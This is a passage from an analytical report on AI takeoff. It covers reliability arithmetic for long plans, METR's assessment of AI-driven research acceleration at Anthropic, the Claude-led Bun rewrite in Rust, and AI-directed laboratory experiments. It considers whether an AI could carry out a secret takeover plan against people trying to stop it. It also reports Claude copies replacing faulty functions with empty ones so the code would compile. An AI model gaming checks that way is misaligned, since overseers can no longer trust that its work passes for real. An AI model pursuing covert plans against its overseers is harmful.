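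Raising the success rate on each step by about two percentage points doubles the chance of finishing 32 steps and raises the chance of finishing 100 nearly ninefold. This is a good reason to take sudden change seriously, because steady improvement in reliability can turn a plan that almost always fails into one that often works.

Ten runs are too few to measure the rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, equivalent to 92% to 98.7% per step, so luck could explain much of the difference between the versions. But the later version probably improved, because it also finished a second exercise that no model had finished before, in three of ten runs.

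The steps weren't equally hard. If the model had a 96.3% chance of completing each step and every run stopped at its first failure, runs would average about 18 steps. The average in April was 22. The seven unfinished runs completed about 18 steps each, compared with the 12 expected at a constant 96.3%. The model was therefore probably more reliable than 96.3% on most early steps and less reliable on a few difficult later ones. The improvement in May could have come from getting past one or two of those difficult steps, with no change in performance on the rest.

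### The arithmetic of a long plan

The calculation also treats every failure as final, but a system that notices a mistake can try again. Retrying matters most when individual steps are fairly unreliable. A plan of 100 steps that each work 90% of the time would succeed about once in 38,000 tries if a single failure ruined it.

Now suppose that the system notices 90% of its failures and repeats the step. In each attempt, there is a 90% chance that the step works, a 9% chance that it fails and the system tries again, and a 1% chance that it fails without anyone noticing, which ruins the plan. If *p* is the chance that an attempt works and *d* is the share of failures that the system notices:

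chance that a step ends correctly = p ÷ (1 − d × (1 − p))

This gives each step a 0.9 ÷ 0.91, or 98.9%, chance of ending correctly. All 100 steps then end correctly about one time in three, and the 100 steps take about 110 attempts in total.

| Share of failures noticed | Chance that the plan succeeds | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 105 |
| 90% | 33% | 110 |
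| 99% | 89% | 111 |
| All | 100% | 111 |

If an AI notices 90% of its failures and retries those steps, that helps as much as cutting the failure rate of each step from 10% to 1.1%. An AI can therefore carry out a long plan without being nearly perfect at every step, which weakens the objection that all complex systems make mistakes. METR's original paper gives this some support, attributing much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

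But the system can only repeat a step once it knows the step failed, so feedback time determines how long the plan takes. 110 attempts take less than two minutes at one second each and about two years at one week each. A program can often check software in seconds or minutes, but laboratory work with cells or materials can take days or weeks to give a result.

In this example, retries add only about ten weeks to the two years, because even a flawless system would need 100 attempts. Whether it could go faster depends on why each attempt takes a week. If the week is spent waiting for a test result, a system that could rely on its steps working could skip the test and start the next step immediately. If the step itself takes a week, perhaps because cells have to grow, perfect planning doesn't help unless the system finds a plan with fewer steps or can do several at once.

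First-try success matters more when most attempts fail, as they often do with a new technology. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the system notices every failure, completing 100 steps takes about 1,000 attempts. That is 17 minutes at one second per attempt, but about 19 years at one week per attempt. Better prediction could cut the 19 years to about two if it made nearly every attempt work. The defender of a fast takeoff is right that checking can replace first-try success in software, but as the critic says, this takes much longer where each check is slow.

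### What the independence assumption hides

This arithmetic assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but often both fail for the same reason. METR found this when it tested GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of one and a half to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again would have helped.

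Long plans can also be easier if a system consistently fails on the same tasks. If it knows which tasks it always completes, it can try to build its plan from those, and it could then complete a far longer plan than we would predict from its 50% horizon. This works only if the system can judge its own abilities and the goal doesn't require a skill it lacks.

A system may also notice its mistakes late. The next table assumes that every check finds every mistake, and that the system then repeats all the steps since the previous check. Each of the 100 steps still works 90% of the time.

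| When the system checks | Attempts at a step | Time at one second each | Time at one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 111 | 2 minutes | 2 years |
| After every 10 steps | 287 | 5 minutes | 5.5 years |
| After every 20 steps | 822 | 14 minutes | 16 years |
| Only at the end | 3.8 million | 44 days | 72,000 years |

An AI could write software successfully while rarely checking its work, but a builder of new machines would need to check more often unless each part was very likely to work. Engineers therefore test components before assembling them, as the Manhattan Project did with its uranium bomb.

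Some steps can't be undone. If ten of the 100 steps are irreversible and each works 90% of the time, the plan fails about two times in three even if the system repairs every other mistake. In a secret plan, any step that alerts people may be irreversible. AISI's exercise didn't test this danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that the model can carry out a long series of steps against weak security, but not that it could do so while someone was trying to stop it.

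### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

One of the largest successes so far depended on quick and frequent checks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. They translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he has an interest in the result. The programmer Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. He found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and concluded that the Rust version of Bun was in everyday use.

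Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing its reasoning, and another corrected them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete version took about two days, but none of it worked yet.

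The copies spent most of the remaining time finding and fixing errors. The compiler, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, found about 16,000. Once the program ran, Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks on its behaviour. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. This took 135 rounds of testing, by Sumner's count. At one round a week, they would have taken more than two and a half years.

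Users and developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the checks had missed. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but the Rust version left that code out of the finished program. A second copy of the same model may well miss the same errors as the first, so two such reviewers can catch far fewer errors than two whose mistakes are independent.

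Minutes after the main translation began, Sumner noticed copies of Claude interfering with one another's files. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions each time, and the work continued. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can finish a huge task when errors show up quickly, but weaker evidence that it can do so alone. The task was also a translation, so the copies had a working program to imitate and a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

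### Research that the agents couldn't rescue

AI agents (systems that use tools on their own to carry out tasks) did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what a good result would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished AI research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

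The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, then abandoned the ideas too soon.

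The agents noticed that something was wrong. Each could send drafts to a separate copy of the model for review, and the reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. One agent considered and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that the method it was looking for couldn't exist. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

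In a calculation of a plan's chance of success, these failures would count as noticed but not repaired. Repeating a step helps only if the system does something different the second time, and a system can know that a paper is poor without knowing how to make it good. The agents also received most of their feedback within hours, so slow experiments can't explain the failure. Kirgis and colleagues add that the reviews may not have been very perceptive, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts on two bad papers.

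Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The original authors had spent months on their papers, but they helped choose the agents' budget and thought it was enough for the single question each agent received. When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in much the same way, except that it used up its money in about two days. It also found data from a real-world setting, which was a clear improvement.

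METR's November tests suggest that newer models still have trouble with judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

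## What has been observed inside AI companies

Inside an AI company, agents work with researchers who can supply the judgement the agents lack. AI could therefore speed up research well before it can run a whole project by itself, and recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that this speedup has already begun.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff reviewed the company's internal data. According to METR's list, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, the computing power used in each area, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.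 In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also considered evidence it couldn't publish, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

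Some of this evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old pace. People outside a company may therefore notice an acceleration months late, which is a problem for anyone who expects a slow takeoff to give plenty of warning.

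METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a lack of compute, data or better algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is less sure of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast. AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for METR's lower and higher figures, keeping AI's share at 80%.

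| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI's added contribution | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

The earlier pace already included some help from AI, so the total effect of AI is probably larger than the last column suggests.

Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure from the public version. The podcast host Rodriguez goes through the rest in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but wouldn't explain why it has lasted so long. However, METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens the evidence from timing. AI's contribution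 seems clearest in the months since then, for which METR has the least data.

Claude mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. However, Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon. By Anthropic's own count, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year, but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Both findings can be true if that quarter is mainly supervised or less important work.

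So AI can accelerate AI research without being reliable enough to do it alone. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The growth models' feedback loop may therefore start gradually, while people are still checking the work. But this kind of acceleration is not evidence that an AI could complete a long plan without human help, let alone one that people were trying to stop.

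### Doubts about the doubling

Rodriguez thinks the best objection she has seen is Toby Ord's. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI still accounts for 80% of the extra progress, it speeds up research by a factor of only 1.3.

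The gap between the two estimates is fairly small in absolute terms. Over a year, progress at 1.9 times the old rate exceeds progress at 1.4 times by about six months of progress at the old rate, and one large training run could plausibly produce a jump of that size. METR's finding about computing power doesn't rule this out, because computing power can grow steadily on average while a company uses it in a few large runs. These jumps would average out over a decade, but they matter a lot when the period of faster growth is only a year long. If Ord is right, progress should fall back to about 1.4 times the old rate until the next unusually large run.

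Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable answer to Ord's objection, but only people with access to that evidence can judge how good the answer is.

METR also repeated its calculation with different statistical methods, different tests and some of the models left out, and nearly always got a factor of about two. This makes the result less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice in the analysis, but Anthropic's earlier pace may still not be a fair baseline. If the company improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, even a normal pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. Its progress does look less dramatic compared with other companies' models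 than with its own past, possibly because it was catching up. METR suggests another explanation, that competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Because the tests in the index are easy to grade, scores may also have risen faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary research. But the measurements could also understate progress. AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, yet AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. If so, a figure based on the whole year would be too low for the end of the year.

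### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It admits the public has to trust its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff disagreed about what to conclude.

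Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and called the information commercially sensitive. The first reason is a real safety concern, but the second would apply even if publication were safe, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

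METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Under a separate arrangement with Anthropic, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff now have company computers, office space and access to many internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto their findings. This should make it harder for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome result, though outsiders still won't be able to repeat the analysis.

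The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. The company has defined a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also updated this threshold, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. The uncertainty in any such estimate is far larger than the gap of 0.03, so the data couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

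METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in its stock market listing documents that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. A company can therefore reach a planned warning point before anyone, including the company, is sure that it has.

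### Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that AI was automating only short research tasks. He returned to the argument in November, adding figures from Google. He reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict. He attributes the difference to tests that leave out much of the confusion of real work.

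OpenAI reports that people had to help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, which supports him on reliability. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, all of which eventually succeeded, and each independently had a 50% chance of needing help, the whole project would run without human help about once in 1,000 attempts. The chance would be lower at the rate OpenAI reports, which is above 50%.

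The agents can still save a lot of time. If a person spends 15 minutes helping with a task that would otherwise take them six hours, they could supervise about 24 such tasks in the time it used to take to do one. (The 15 minutes is an invented figure, and a person who had to check every result carefully would save much less.) An agent that often needs a little help can therefore be very useful to a company but unable to carry out a secret plan against people, because it can't ask them for help with that plan.

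METR's report uses a year of data, including data on models Naam couldn't have seen, to answer his September claim that there was no sign of faster progress. It also weakens the argument that because AI can do only short tasks alone, it isn't speeding up research much, since most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI that assists people.

METR's results don't refute Naam's other points. METR measured well-specified tasks and doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier ones, which is the limitation Naam criticizes in the tests. It studied only Anthropic, so its results can't explain why the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew so slowly. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The two companies may differ, or agents at both may be improving quickly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messy ones. Applying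 METR's index and OpenAI's measure of real tasks to the same company over the same months could show which explanation is right.

A twofold acceleration also doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, and Naam doubts that it can. Anthropic might double its normal pace and then stay there. METR's hints that some growth rates have risen again would fit a self-sustaining loop, but one year with only a few new models is too short to distinguish a one-time increase from the start of continuing acceleration.

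### Whether chips or ideas limit AI research

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check the results. AI systems improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers, so on this view they should soon become very good at AI research. Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, thinks the supply of chips for experiments limits progress.

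Both can be right, because a result can be easy to check in principle but take a lot of computing power to check in practice. A computer can verify a formal proof in seconds, whereas testing a new way to train a large model may require training one. For example, if each test needs 1,000 chips for a day, a company with 100,000 chips for research can run 100 tests a day, whether its researchers have 100 ideas or a million. With a million ideas, they can pick better ones to test, but they still have to pick without knowing how most of the ideas would perform.

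Patel's comparison fits some research tasks better than others. An agent that tries to make a training program run faster can measure the speed and confirm that the output hasn't changed. But it may take months to see whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America gives choosing a direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success) is hard to apply, because the training needs a clear and reasonably quick signal. AI may therefore improve much faster at carrying out experiments than at choosing research directions.

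METR's findings count somewhat against McGrew's view in the short term, because METR looked for a shortage of computing power for experiments and didn't expect one to stop progress within a year. But Anthropic is using more computing power, even if that growth doesn't explain the acceleration. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI would have to keep accelerating research using only existing chips. Anthropic's experience can't show whether that would work, because its supply of computing power is growing. Outsiders also can't estimate how much of the added computing power the research needed, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

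### From faster work to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal polls, staff using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

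*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows that even a fourfold productivity gain would be a strong claim. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be just as happy without any AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

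People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 experiment by METR, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could do with AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Today's systems are far better than the ones they used, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current productivity, but the error in their estimates is still a good reason to distrust a quick poll. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, and the median answers were that AI made people three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

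Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. His result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which may not be true when it takes almost no effort to write. The Bun translation, for example, produced more than half a million new lines that were mostly supposed to do what the old ones already did.

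Two studies cover larger groups of programmers. In a study by He and colleagues, 802 developers produced pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, at 2.09 times their baseline rate. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Pull requests and coding activity measure intermediate work. Releases are closer to what users receive, but they don't measure value directly, because a release can be useful or trivial.

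Amdahl's law, which says how much a slow step limits a whole project, offers one explanation for the gap. If part of the work becomes *k* times faster and the whole becomes *g* times faster, that part originally took this share of the time:

share = (1 − 1 ÷ g) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ k)

The table applies this to the highest coding figure from Demirer, Musolff and Yang, and to the staff poll combined with the speed-up of about 1.7 from METR's central guesses.

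| Work that became faster | Gain in that work | Gain in the result | Implied share of the original time | Largest possible gain from that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, in the study of releases | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Work by Anthropic's staff | 12 times | 1.7 times | 44% | 1.8 times |

The second row is especially rough, because the staff compared their work with and without AI, while METR compared the company's pace with its pace in earlier years. But it shows how individuals could speed up hugely while the company's pace less than doubles. If the shares stayed fixed, making the staff's work infinitely fast would barely speed Anthropic up any further, and more acceleration would have to come from the other parts of the process, such as waiting for training runs.

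When one kind of work becomes easier, real research groups change the shares by doing more of it in place of something slower. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." A team that works this way needs less judgement about which idea to try, so it can gain more than the table shows, but it also runs more experiments and needs the chips to run them.

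## Experiments in which AI must produce a physical result

An AI researcher who gives Claude ten ideas can often learn within hours or days which ones work, because the experiments run on computers. A chemist or engineer may have to wait much longer. Quinn (2026) argues in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that this difference in feedback time deserves more attention as a source of disagreement about takeoff. An AI agent gets detailed error messages within milliseconds when it compiles a program, but it waits far longer when it pays a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory.

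The table shows how many tests someone could do in a year if each test had to wait for the result of the one before. The three weeks for a protein test is an assumption, and the other figures come from cases described in this report.

| Test | Time to a result | Tests in a row in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Compile a small program | less than a second | more than 30 million |
| Make a protein in a test tube without living cells | 20 hours | 438 |
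| Order a new protein and see whether it binds its target | about 3 weeks | 17 |
| Make a new computer chip on an existing production line | 14 to 24 weeks | 2 or 3 |
| Run a large vaccine trial during a pandemic | about 5 months | 2 |

Tests also differ in how much they reveal. A software error message usually shows which line failed and often why, whereas a protein test may show only that the protein didn't bind. An AI working on proteins may therefore need more attempts as well as more time for each.

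Some people used to worry that only seconds might pass between the first AGI and "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume everything. Quinn points out that this required the AI to succeed at nanotechnology on its first try, without going through a stage where it needed long trial and error. Today's systems are far from superintelligent, but experiments with them show which parts of physical work AI already speeds up and which still take as long as before.

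### Novices with an AI adviser

In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, the AI has no hands and needs a person to follow its instructions. The closest thing to a test of this step is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. They assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, but they could try each one as often as they liked.

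Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without AI (6.6%) completed it. So few people succeeded that this comparison gives little evidence of AI's effect. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

On the individual task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they added after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. AI probably helped novices somewhat, but not enough to make them competent laboratory workers,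 since more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core sequence after as much as 156 hours in the laboratory.

The models had already beaten human experts on written tests of biology, so gaps in the models' textbook knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone use them. The models also made mistakes on the task that needed the most analysis.

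Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The set-up also makes AI look weaker than it might be in a takeover plan, because the participants were in charge and had to know what to ask. An AI running the project could tell its helper what to do next, ask for photographs and notice problems the helper had missed. It could also hire a professional laboratory instead of relying on novices.

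### Laboratories that AI directs

Some researchers have tried to replace the helper with robots. In 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that in 17 days its A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning program analyzed X-ray data from the products. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and adjusted some of them after earlier attempts failed.

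A group led by the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and that the software had misidentified it as a new, ordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better but defended the project as a demonstration of automated synthesis.

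The robots carried out hundreds of experiments in under three weeks, but an error in the checking program affected many results at once. Running more experiments couldn't reveal the error, so outside chemists had to find it.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a result that is easier to measure. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and dozens of other possible ingredients. The amount of light shows how much protein the mixture produced. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and that laboratories like this one can remove it.

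*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed each round, the lab's robots ran it, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next.

| Round | Different mixtures tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | Adjusted ingredient solutions so that the robots measured them more accurately |
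| 2 | 1,656 | Began buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 asked for |
| 3 | 3,586 | Improved the DNA and the bacterial extract after this round |
| 4 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, more data and a rival team's new paper |
| 5 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 7,809 | Used a different scoring method |

(Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 mixtures, slightly more than these rows add up to, and R&D World reports 36,000 experiments.)

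The lowest cost fell in every round. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team had recently reported, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 also showed some ability to predict what would work. Before it saw the other team's paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients behind that team's savings.

It is hard to tell how much of the 40% saving was due to GPT-5. Cheaper minor ingredients account for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram. The rest came from using less DNA and bacterial extract for each gram of protein, and Ginkgo's staff had improved both materials between the third and fourth rounds. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 also had access to the internet and the rival paper for the first time. Nobody ran a comparison in which human scientists had the same robots and improved materials.

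Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo. They took the $698 figure from the rival team's publication, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. The project improved an established process for one standard protein, which is far from inventing a new kind of machine.

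The timing gives some support to both sides of the takeoff debate. Each round took about a month on average, but the protein needed only about 20 hours to form. Six reactions in a row would take five days, about 3% of the six months. Most of the time therefore went on work that more robots and better organisation might shorten, such as preparing ingredients and running hundreds of plates through a limited number of machines. Without that delay, the six rounds could take less than a week. But somebody would first have to build a larger laboratory and keep it supplied, and in this experiment people still prepared the ingredients and loaded them into the machines.

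Testing many mixtures at once saved far more time than better planning could have. The 29,527 reactions took 20 hours each, so running them one after another would have taken 67 years. The laboratory could run many of them together because the mixtures within a round didn't depend on one another. The six rounds had to happen in order because GPT-5 used the results of each to design the next.

### Protein designs that work the first time

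A hit rate is the share of new designs that work when someone makes and tests them, so it measures first-try success directly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports August 2026 hit rates for "binders", small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview each achieved more than 20% across 15 targets, with little human involvement after a long opening prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's estimate that 10 to 15% is typical in the field. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins, so the results are better evidence than a company's test of its own work.

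eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Mythos Preview reached 40% on one target, compared with 3.7% for people who entered an earlier competition. The entrants may have used older tools, so the comparison probably overstates Claude's advantage, but a tenfold difference is still large.

The next table shows how many designs someone would have to test for a 95% chance that at least one works, if the designs succeed or fail independently.

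| Hit rate | Designs needed |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | 80 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 40% | 6 |

Testing six designs instead of 80 saves a lot of money but perhaps no time, because a firm that can test 80 proteins in one batch takes about as long to test six. According to The Next Web, this physical testing still takes weeks. Claude mainly shortened the design work, which used to take protein engineers months for each target.

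Higher hit rates start to save time when a project needs several new parts. If a device needs ten different binders and each design has a 40% chance of working, testing one design for each part produces a full working set about once in 9,500 attempts. Testing six designs for each part in parallel gives a 62% chance of finding all ten binders in the first round. An AI could therefore often get a full set of parts within weeks without being especially reliable on any single design. It would then need at least one more round to find out whether the parts work together, and building a factory would require much more than ten working binders.

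The designs weren't really independent either. Hit rates for individual targets ranged from 90% down to zero, and for a target at zero, more designs of the same kind might all fail for the same reason. Most of the targets were also well studied, and researchers often use them to compare methods. Protein design has the large public record of measured structures that made AlphaFold possible, so these results don't show how well Claude would do in a field without one.

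### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found something new in biology, not just improved on a known method. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool, and researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in DNA. Claude found a somewhat similar pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

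Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of such enzymes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent then spotted the pattern. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this kind of analysis.

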